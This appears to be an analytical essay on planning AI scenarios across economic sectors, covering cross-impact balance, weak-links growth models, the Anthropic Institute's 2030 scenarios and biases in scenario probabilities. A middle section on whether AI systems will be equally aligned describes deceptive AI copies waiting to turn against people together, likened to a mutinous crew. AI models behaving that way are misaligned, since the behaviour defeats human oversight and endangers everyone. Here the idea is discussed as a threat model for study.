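Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019), in *Large-scale scenarios as 'boundary conditions'*, concluded that a planner can take a larger scenario as fixed and fit a local one inside it only if the local actors are too weak to push the larger system from one scenario into another. In their examples, Jamaica belongs to a regional group with little influence on the world economy, so a planner there can treat global scenarios as given. Doing the same for Denmark is questionable because it belongs to the EU, which might change the global scenario. Among AI users, a hospital association is more like Jamaica, while the software industry is more like the EU because AI developers depend on its spending.

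A test of the shortcut used an invented world whose three global factors were trade, security and economic performance. Four of the 36 combinations were consistent. Allowing for disturbances of up to three points merged the four into two, because some of them changed into each other easily. When a region and a country were added, the full calculation gave 20 consistent scenarios, or 18 after merging, while the shortcut gave 15, missing only minor ones. But the share of starting points that led to each scenario changed a lot, rising from 43% to 64% for one regional outcome, so planners should not use those shares as probabilities.

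Kemp-Benedict and colleagues also describe "bubbles", places that follow a different scenario from the world around them. Their example is the Scandinavian welfare states, which have lasted. They think the world economy favours the American model, and that a smaller push would move these states towards it than would move the United States towards the Scandinavian one.

Hospitals in the three-factor mixed world are a bubble of this kind. Shallow use totals +1 and deep use totals −1, so any new pressure of more than 2 points towards deep use would make hospitals switch to it. A severe shortage of doctors might be enough. Planners can use the size of this margin to see which differences between sectors are fragile.

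### Choosing a few scenarios from the survivors

Larger tables can leave too many consistent combinations to read. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues list a study of Germany's energy transition that produced 1,725 storylines for statistical analysis and described four in detail. The textbook suggests diversity sampling. In its simplest form, the planner counts how many factors differ between each pair of combinations and picks a set whose members differ as much as possible.

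Selecting the scenarios that differ most from each other can exclude mixed worlds. Suppose four sectors each use AI either deeply or shallowly. A world of deep use everywhere and a world of shallow use everywhere differ in all four sectors, the maximum possible, while a world with two deep sectors and two shallow ones differs from each of them in only two. A planner who wanted two scenarios would therefore get the two uniform worlds, unless a pair of exactly opposite mixed worlds also passed the consistency check. It is safer to reserve a place for a mixed world before the computer starts choosing.

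Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that cross-impact balance returns an end state without the sequence of events that produces it. Their newer approach, a program also called Polyscene, starts from a description of the present and a list of possible events. Each event has conditions that must hold before it can happen and changes that it makes. The analyst also writes rules for the whole sequence, such as that an oil embargo can't continue after the cartel behind it has split. The program searches for every acceptable chain of events up to a maximum length and returns one scenario for each different combination of outcomes on the factors the analyst cares about. It doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures get no preference.

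Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on relations between six countries, using data as of 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. With at most five events, the program returned eight scenarios. Across them, five pairs were at war, including all three that were at war by the start of 2026. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2% of the time.

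That result is weaker than it looks. A newspaper reader in 2021 would also have beaten random choice, and although the starting data were from 2021, the developers wrote the program's rules after the wars had started. In a second test, on shipping routes, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but they missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

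The same approach works on the software and hospital example. The world starts with shallow use everywhere and loose rules, and there are four possible events:

- Software firms start using AI deeply.
- Hospitals start using AI deeply, which requires deep use in software firms and loose rules.
- The government tightens the rules, which requires deep use in software firms.
- Hospitals cut back, which requires strict rules.

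Five different combinations of outcomes can arise within three events. Cross-impact balance kept only the two stable ones, and the other three are still changing. For example, if hospitals adopt AI before the government tightens the rules, the world after three events has deep use everywhere and strict rules until hospitals cut back. If cutting back takes five years, a scenario for 2030 should describe that world. Planners who keep only the stable combinations may therefore miss the one that exists on the date they care about.

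### Whether AI systems will be alike

Any table of scores includes an assumption about how strongly sectors push one another towards the same outcome. The most far-reaching argument for convergence is that advanced AI systems may all be aligned to about the same degree, a possibility AI safety researchers have debated since 2020. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals that its developers and users intend. If advanced systems are all equally aligned, a scenario in which hospitals have trustworthy AI while banks have AI with hidden goals is very unlikely.

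The argument starts from the fact that training an advanced system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer can run many copies as soon as training ends. Most organisations will find it cheaper to buy access to a copy than to train their own system. Rivals who do train their own, such as governments that don't trust a foreign system, will imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will then use the first advanced systems to build later ones, or adapt them directly, so the later systems will inherit the good or bad properties of the first. Reckless newcomers will eventually be able to afford a system similar to the first ones, but by then the leading systems will be much more advanced.

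People with aligned AI would then rarely have to compete against misaligned AI, because the two would seldom exist at the same time. Copies of one system could easily cooperate. Deceptive copies could all wait and turn against people together, so there might be no smaller incident to warn society first. The alignment of the first advanced system would therefore matter enormously.

Critics replied that developers may use the same algorithms but adapt their models on different data for different jobs, and that this later training could change how aligned a model is. Supporters answered that a sufficiently general system can already do each job, so adapting it only points it to the right task without changing its goals. This is the main disagreement, and it matters for sector scenarios because if later training does change a model's goals, a hospital's AI and a bank's AI could be differently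 aligned even though both started as the same model.

Experiments with neural networks give the argument for similarity some support. Beyond a certain size, separately trained networks tend to make more similar predictions as they grow. But these experiments measure average error on test data, which a rare, dangerous action would barely affect.

Critics and supporters also disagreed about whether similar systems would cooperate. People are very similar and still fight, and even identical copies can have conflicting interests if each one wants something for itself or its own user. Critics expected warning signs because they thought AI systems would deceive people over small things before large ones, as people do, and some would get caught. Supporters compared AI systems to a mutinous crew that stays quiet until it is strong enough to win.

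Whether small failures give warning before large ones affects how much outcomes differ between sectors. If small failures come first, they will probably happen where AI has the most freedom, for instance in software firms, and hospitals will have time to react. Outcomes would then differ more between sectors. If no failures come until AI systems act together, every sector could have the same outcome, and a hospital's rule that a doctor approves each diagnosis would be little protection against AI that controlled the power grid. This is a good reason to keep at least one scenario in a set where all sectors have the same outcome.

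Short of such a catastrophe, equally aligned systems can still produce very different results. Suppose hospitals and software firms use the same model, which makes a harmful mistake once in every 10,000 actions. Hospitals use it for a million actions a year, which produces 100 mistakes, and doctors catch all but 5. Software firms use it for ten million actions, which produces 1,000 mistakes, but they check only a random tenth of the work, so about 900 mistakes get through.

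### Suppliers, competition and rules

Shared suppliers push sectors towards similar outcomes even if alignment isn't an issue. When a developer releases a better model, banks and councils can buy it on the same day, and an outage affects both. But a better model doesn't help a sector that has already reached a limit of its own. For example, if AI capability rises from 1 to 5, software firms might be able to use all of it while the law keeps hospitals at level 2.

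| AI capability | Use in software firms | Use in hospitals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

While AI is weak, its capability limits both sectors, so they move together. As it improves, the legal limit starts to matter, and the same improvement from the same supplier makes the two sectors less alike. Even with no legal limit, one model can perform very differently from job to job, as OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks showed.

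Competition pushes firms in the same market towards similar behaviour. If one insurer halves its costs with AI, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. This pressure is much weaker between sectors, because a patient who needs surgery can't go to a software firm instead. Public services and licensed professions face little competition at all. Competitors also sometimes gain by being different, as when most banks have automated their customer service and one attracts customers by advertising that a person answers the phone. Competition is therefore a good reason to give similar firms a single row, but it gives little reason to expect hospitals and software firms to end up alike.

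Governments and professional bodies copy one another's rules, which also pushes towards convergence, but this often makes countries more alike without doing the same for sectors. If every country adopts a rule that a doctor must approve each diagnosis, hospitals become more alike across the world, while the gap in AI use between hospitals and software firms becomes permanent in every country. An AI law covering all sectors would do more to bring sectors together, but common rules and suppliers don't guarantee similar use. Danish firms use AI far more than Romanian ones, although both are in the EU single market and can buy the same models.

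Cross-impact balance can show how strong a local barrier must be to withstand these forces. In an example with ten sectors, each sector adds 1 point to the score for its own level of AI use in the other nine and subtracts 1 point from the score for the opposite level. The only consistent combinations are deep use everywhere and shallow use everywhere. In any mixture, the sectors in the minority are under more pressure to switch than to stay. If nine sectors use AI deeply, they put 9 points of pressure on hospitals, the tenth sector, which is more than any single barrier could offset on a scale that stops at 3.

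Real sectors don't affect one another so evenly. A retailer's chatbot has almost no effect on a hospital, and perhaps only software suppliers, insurers and drug companies matter much to hospitals. If each exerts a pull of 1 point, a barrier of 3 is enough for hospitals to stay shallow. Experts who give every pair of sectors a small positive score to be safe will therefore rule out mixed worlds without noticing. They should leave a score at zero unless someone can name the transaction, law or group of workers that connects the two sectors.

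On this evidence, AI capability and prices will probably converge across sectors, and if people lost control of AI, the effects would probably converge too. Adoption and autonomy probably won't converge by 2030 where laws, licences or the nature of the work limit them. The case for convergence would be much stronger if governments removed the legal limits, or if AI systems became reliable enough that insurers charged hospitals more for working without them.

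## Working out economy-wide results from different sector outcomes

Once the rows of a scenario are consistent with each other, a planner usually wants totals, such as economic growth and the number of people out of work. Averaging the sectors, with more weight on bigger ones, works when they have changed by similar amounts. It badly overstates growth when a few have grown much more than the rest, because an economy with ten times as much software still needs nurses, houses and food.

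### Combining unequal sectors

How much an average misleads depends on the elasticity of substitution between the outputs of different sectors. If hospital care becomes 10% more expensive relative to software and people then buy about 5% less care for each unit of software, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity is above 1, either sector's output can largely replace the other's.

For two sectors of equal size and an elasticity of s, total output is

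Y = (0.5 x₁^r + 0.5 x₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two sectors' outputs as multiples of today's. The earlier calculation about AI-written code used the same formula with s = 0.25.

Suppose AI makes the first sector ten times as productive and leaves the second unchanged, and no workers or machines move between them. With s = 0.5, r is −1, so total output is 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.8 times today's. However much the first sector's output grew, total output would stay below 1/0.5 = 2 times today's. If both sectors instead became 5.5 times as productive, which is the average of ten and one, total output would be 5.5 times today's, about three times as much as in the unequal case.

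With s = 2, r is 0.5, and the unequal pair produces (0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × 1)² = 4.3 times today's output. Output has no ceiling, because buyers can switch to what the first sector makes.

| Elasticity | One sector at 10, the other at 1 | Ceiling as the first sector grows without limit | Both sectors at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | None | 5.5 |

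The average is a close approximation while gaps between sectors are small. If the first sector becomes only 10% more productive, total output rises by 4.8% with s = 0.5, compared with 5% using the average. Most executives still reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity in early 2026, so an average may be good enough for next year's budget, but not for a 2030 scenario in which software firms have become far more productive than others.

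The formula works for any number of sectors if the planner replaces each 0.5 with that sector's share of spending today. When s = 0.5, the planner divides each share by the sector's output multiple, adds the results and divides 1 by the sum. The numbers below are invented.

| Sector | Share of spending today | Output multiple | Share ÷ multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 10 | 0.010 |
| Other office-based services | 30% | 3 | 0.100 |
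| Health and education | 20% | 1.2 | 0.167 |
| Everything else | 40% | 1.1 | 0.364 |
| Sum | 100% | | 0.640 |

Total output is 1/0.640 = 1.56 times today's, while the weighted average is 2.58. If software reached 100 instead of 10, the total would rise only to 1.58. If "everything else" reached 1.2 instead of 1.1, the total would rise to 1.64. A planner who wants a better growth figure should therefore spend time on the largest slow sector rather than on software.

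### Where the workers go

Over a year or two, it is reasonable to assume that workers stay in their current sectors. Over a decade, many will move, and when the elasticity is below 1 they move out of the sector that AI has improved. In the two-sector example with s = 0.5, total output is highest when 24% of workers are in the fast sector and 76% in the slow one. Output is then 2.3 times today's level, compared with 1.8 times if nobody moves, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4 times today's level. This assumes that everyone can work equally well in either sector.

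The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes four players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has risen because they could earn more elsewhere. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. The same happens to any service whose productivity lags, and as people keep buying it, it takes up more of their spending.

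In the example, the slow sector's share of spending rises from 50% to 76%. The first tenfold improvement in the fast sector raises total output by 131%, the second by 43% and the third by only 14%, because the improving sector makes up a shrinking share of the economy. A health ministry could therefore face a rapidly growing wage bill even if AI has changed nothing in its hospitals.

### The weak-links argument

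The economist Charles Jones and his co-authors use similar reasoning to predict that even very capable AI will raise growth slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

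History gives the argument some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, notes that US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have predicted much faster growth.

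Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the most that automation could add if machines did some share of the economy's work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed:

output multiple = (1 / (1 − share))^(s / (1 − s))

For half the economy and s = 0.5 this gives 2, the ceiling in the two-sector example.

| Share of the economy automated | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
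|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The choice of s matters a lot once AI does a large share of the work. In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used 0.3. They couldn't measure substitution between tasks directly, but they argue that it must be lower than substitution between machines and workers in general. For the latter, they cite an average estimate of 0.3 and recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew very rapidly. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

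According to Conversable Economist, Jones's essay estimates a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. That matches an elasticity of 0.2. Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* also gives 0.2 as the elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's paper, so they seem to have lowered their estimate since March. The change cuts the estimated gain from automating half the economy from 35% to 19%.

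These ceilings are too low if workers AI replaces can do the remaining work. In the two-sector example, letting them move to that work doubled the ceiling. So how easily people can change occupation may matter as much as the elasticity.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even though existing machines would have kept improving. The estimate depends on how many tasks firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". Using ChatGPT's figures, they find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT gave, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, so this part of the evidence is fragile.

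They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This is a sign that the model breaks down there, not a forecast. Bayesian Investor reports 13% growth in 2040 for the fastest case in the version published by July.

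Weak links also make failures more damaging. In the two-sector formula with s = 0.5, an accident that halves one sector's output cuts the total by a third, while the average of the two sectors' outputs falls by only a quarter. Jones similarly argues that someone who misused AI to hack the financial system could do great damage by breaking one link. A scenario in which AI adds little to growth could still include very large losses.

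### Whether AI will reach the lagging sectors

The main counter-argument is that the slow sectors won't stay slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to how seriously each group takes weak links. Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by about 2030. After that, the elasticity would hardly matter, because limits such as energy supply would replace human labour as the bottleneck. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

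In the two-sector formula, with s = 0.5 and the sectors at 10 and 1, doubling the fast sector raises total output by 5%, while doubling the slow one raises it by 83%. Even a modest improvement in building or care work would therefore raise total output more than another large gain in software.

Bayesian Investor cites as evidence that AI has quickly matched people on longer and longer cognitive tasks, and that robots have begun to learn dexterous movements. The evidence on cognitive tasks is strong, but extending the trend to physical work is a much bigger assumption. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep doing for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night and rewiring a renovated building. Tawil also expects less disruption in physical and social work, but warns that fast progress could disrupt it too.

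Robots wouldn't remove every weak link either. A law requiring a doctor to approve each diagnosis would still limit hospitals even if robots could do everything else. Bayesian Investor replies that economic expansion won't need any jobs that resist automation, perhaps including dementia care. But if people spend a larger share of their income on care as they get richer, care becomes a larger part of the economy, and its slow growth holds back overall growth more. This is Baumol's argument again, and it seems the stronger one for measured GDP, though a country could build factories and power stations very quickly while its hospitals changed little.

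### The Anthropic Institute's model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines weak links with a labour market in which people have trouble changing occupation. It covers the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper in September. Korinek also worked on the IMF scenarios and Jones on the weak-links research, so the paper isn't independent support for either.

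The model has two groups of workers. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. The other group is everyone else, such as builders and electricians. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5.

Each scenario sets five numbers about AI: the share of the economy's tasks it can affect, how often people use it on those tasks, how much it raises productivity when they do, how much of the work it does without a worker, and how many new tasks people gain for each one they lose. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it on 40% of those, so they use it on 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of all tasks. It raises productivity on each of these by about 57%, a log gain of 0.45. Labour receives 60% of income, so overall productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, mainly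 because businesses also invest more, which makes the capital stock 13.8% larger.

Automation reduces the number of cognitive workers that firms want, while demand for other workers rises as the economy grows richer. Firms would keep most of their cognitive workers if cognitive pay fell immediately, but in the model only half of the pay gap closes each year, so firms lay people off. Displaced workers can look for jobs in the other group, but in normal times searching there is only 17% as effective as searching in their own group. Korinek and colleagues keep that figure in the modest scenario and lower it to 8% in the substantial one and 4% in the extreme one.

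| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI performs | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks AI does without a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
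| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI, although each group's pay changes by a very different amount. Builders and care assistants gain because a much richer economy needs them and AI can't do their work, as Baumol would have expected. Total pay is almost exactly the same as without AI, so owners of capital receive nearly all the gain in GDP. The government would need to transfer about 9% of GDP a year to keep cognitive workers' income at its level without AI.

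Some of these figures depend heavily on assumptions that have little to do with AI. If cognitive pay adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, it would be 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, unemployment in that group would be 24%. The results also depend on the supply of capital. If investors responded a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage would be 9.2% below its no-AI level instead of 9.7% above it. A planner who uses the 11.9% unemployment rate in a scenario is also adopting these assumptions.

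Even the starting value for labour's share of income is uncertain. The model uses the conventional 60%, while Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026. The two figures probably measure different things, so the change in labour's share is more useful than its level.

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that today's data can't rule out any of them. Nearly all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027.

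### What Americans expect

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the paper in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

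Respondents disagreed widely. Just over half (52%) expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. Some 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40% thought it never would. About 30% thought AI saved no time even on tasks that suited it, and 49% thought it at least halved the time.

Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into the model's inputs and ran the model for the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median results were GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and 4.6% unemployment, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web tool based on the model, rounds these to 10% and about 5%.

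The respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment themselves. The paper also used the substantial scenario's values for the inputs that the survey didn't cover, such as the number of new tasks, so its result is more likely to be near that scenario.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. On the list of tasks, the median cognitive worker's answers implied that AI would be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When workers were asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27%. With that figure, AI's reach would be 0.27 × 0.62 = 17% of the economy's tasks, below the modest scenario's 20%. People may underrate AI in the job they know best, or the list may make AI look more capable than it is in a real job.

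The spread of answers reflects uncertainty about the average outcome, not variation between sectors. Someone who expected AI to transform software and leave hospitals unchanged could give only one figure for the share of tasks people will use AI for.

### Differences the model leaves out

The model divides workers into two groups, those in cognitive occupations and everyone else, and pay, employment and unemployment can differ between them. Within each group, everyone earns the same wage, and workers don't differ by skill, age, region or employer. The groups are defined by occupation, not sector, so a hospital employs people in both, and its doctors are in the same group as programmers and call-centre staff.

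The equations allow a separate rate of AI use for each task, but the three scenarios use one rate for all the cognitive tasks that AI can affect. Separate rates would not change GDP much, because the model assumes that workers move freely within their group, so a programmer can become a doctor as easily as a programmer in another firm. If hospitals and software firms had equal amounts of this cognitive work and the same gains from AI, GDP would be the same whether AI performed 60% of these tasks in both, or 100% in software and 20% in hospitals.

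The cognitive group is uneven. In Korinek and colleagues' data, 28% of the jobs that unemployed sales and office workers find are outside cognitive work, compared with 10% for managers and professionals. A scenario that put these two groups in separate rows could therefore give them very different unemployment rates, even if AI replaced the same share of each.

Anthropic's web tool suggests that displaced programmers might become electricians or nurses, because AI affects those jobs less. But the paper counts health practitioners, which in US statistics include registered nurses, as cognitive workers. In the model's extreme scenario, nurses' pay would therefore fall along with programmers', while the pay of the care assistants who work beside them would rise. A government using the model to plan hospital staffing would need to move nurses into the care assistants' group or give them a group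 of their own.

According to Anthropic, some outside reviewers also questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. More than one reviewer thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, research adds well under 1% to output per worker by 2030, partly because physical tasks still hold research back.

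Korinek and colleagues also leave out robots, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. The 33.6% pay rise for builders and care assistants depends on leaving out robots. If robots could do a large part of their work, these workers might lose much of the increase, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

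## Putting probabilities on detailed scenarios

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, but often more believable. Heterogeneous scenarios are especially prone to this problem because they include separate details for each sector.

Suppose a scenario for 2030 contains eight details, such as "software firms use AI for most of their work" and "the law still requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis". If each has an 80% chance of coming true and they are independent, the chance that all eight do is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The example table, with four kinds of organisation and four outcome variables, had 16 values. Under the same assumptions, the chance that all 16 are right is less than 3%.

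The details of a good scenario are not independent, because some help to cause others. If the first of eight details has an 80% chance and each of the other seven has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have come true, the chance of all eight is 0.8 × 0.95⁷, or 56%. If the eight were independent and each had an 80% chance, it would be 17%. Cross-impact balance looks for outcomes that support one another, so its scenarios should have a better chance than that, though no scenario can be more likely than its least likely detail.

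People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. For example, "a faulty diagnostic tool will kill forty patients, insurers will stop covering AI errors, and hospitals will cut back on AI by 2030" can't be more likely than "hospitals will cut back on AI by 2030", because hospitals cut back in every future where the longer statement is true. The longer statement can still seem more likely because it includes a reason for the cutback.

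Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has made this case against energy scenarios, partly in work with David Keith. Morgan's *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* argues that detailed storylines lead people to underestimate the range of possible futures. A vivid route to an outcome makes it harder to think of other routes to it. A planner who has read about the faulty diagnostic tool may forget that hospitals could also cut back because AI costs too much or nurses don't trust it. Morgan also quotes a supporter of scenarios who saw it as an advantage that they can make an event seem more likely and so help a forecast gain acceptance, a view Morgan found "very troubling".

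He gives some evidence that scenarios are too narrow. One of his doctoral students calculated that the ranges around the US Energy Information Administration's coal forecasts should be considerably wider than the range covered by the agency's own scenarios.

### Splitting a possibility into parts

Probabilities also tend to grow when people divide one possibility into several. The psychologist Philip Tetlock saw this in his study of political experts, which ran for almost 20 years. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book on the study, describes an exercise from around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence.

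Tetlock first asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. He then asked them for the probability of each of many narrower scenarios, which combined how separatists did in elections and the referendum with economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. The total was higher, 2.09, among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

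The usual remedy is to scale the probabilities down until they add up to 1. Scaling didn't return the foxes to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. To see why, suppose a forecaster gives hospitals a 20% chance of cutting back on AI, then considers four reasons they might do so and gives each 10%.

| | One question | Four reasons listed | After scaling to 100% |
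|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals keep their AI tools | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Hospitals cut back | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 100% |

The forecaster has learned nothing new about hospitals, but the chance that they cut back has risen from 20% to 33%.

Mixed scenarios far outnumber uniform ones. If AI either transforms or doesn't transform each of ten sectors, there are 1,024 possible patterns, and only two are uniform. A planner who writes six mixed scenarios and two uniform ones, then asks for the probability of each, will probably get too high a total for the mixed ones. Writing four uniform scenarios and one mixed one would probably make the mixed total too low. It is safer to ask for the chance of any mixed outcome before writing the scenarios, and then to check that the probabilities of the mixed scenarios add up to it.

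### Whether scenarios make people more or less confident

Some supporters of scenario planning accept that stories distort judgement and want to use the distortion. People are usually overconfident, so the ranges they give for uncertain quantities are too narrow. In 1993 the management researcher Paul Schoemaker suggested that vivid stories about extreme futures could correct this, because the conjunction fallacy makes the extremes look more likely. He asked MBA students for ranges around their estimates of quantities such as profit margins and market shares. The ranges widened after the students used scenarios.

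In an experiment reported in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 people read either no scenario, one scenario or two about how a quantity, such as Chicago's murder rate, might change. They then forecast that quantity for the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios raised confidence as much as one did.

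The two results conflict less than they seem to, because someone can feel more confident after reading a scenario and still give a wider range. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both confidence and the width of ranges, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain people were. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in confidence in their own workshops with transport experts. They point out that only the 1996 experiment had a control group, and that Schoemaker's students probably knew more about the quantities they were estimating.

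Schoemaker's explanation has not held up well. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that the conjunction effect he proposed did not appear in the transport workshops or in their own similar experiment. The workshops used a different scenario process from Schoemaker's, so they weren't an exact repeat.

Scenarios can also make forecasts less accurate. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked 68 business students to forecast demand for six mobile phones and tablets from 20 weeks of invented sales figures. True average demand was 125 units. Students missed it by an average of 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario, and 23.4 with more extreme ones. Forecasting software missed it by 10.7. The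 scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either.

Goodwin and colleagues think the students believed whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. People planning for AI could easily make the same mistake. In the week after a hospital accident, a scenario in which hospitals reject AI would seem more likely than it had a month earlier.

The wording of the instructions may affect people's estimates more than the stories do. Scenario guides usually ask for outcomes that are extreme but "plausible". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people for high and low values of UK house prices a year ahead, starting from a median of £264,244. The average range was about £76,000 when people were asked for "probable" values, £91,000 for "plausible" values and £193,000 for "surprising" values.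 Estimates of Covid deaths showed a similar pattern. Asking for surprising outcomes is therefore a better way to get extreme ones. But the experiment didn't measure accuracy, so £193,000 could be too wide.

### What training did to accuracy

The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA forecasting tournament, ran a better test because it scored forecasts against real events. The project randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes.

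Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid common errors, such as giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. Probability training taught them to start with a reference class (a group of similar past cases) and to average estimates from models, polls and experts. It also warned them about overconfidence.

The table gives average Brier scores in the first year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores are better.

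| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training did, and scenario training was better than no training. The advantage of scenario training came mainly in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training and kept probability training, which again improved accuracy.

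The scenario course was a short lesson in considering alternatives, so the result doesn't show what happens when people spend months writing storylines. The questions were also short-term, open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Still, people writing storylines tend to neglect a habit that the probability course taught, which is to check first how often similar events have happened. For example, before asking what might make hospitals abandon AI, a forecaster could ask how often hospitals have abandoned other widely used technologies within four years.

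### Why correlation decides how likely mixed futures are

The probability of a mixed future depends on how the sectors' outcomes are related as well as on the forecast for each sector. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of transforming each of ten sectors by 2030. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten end up alike is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

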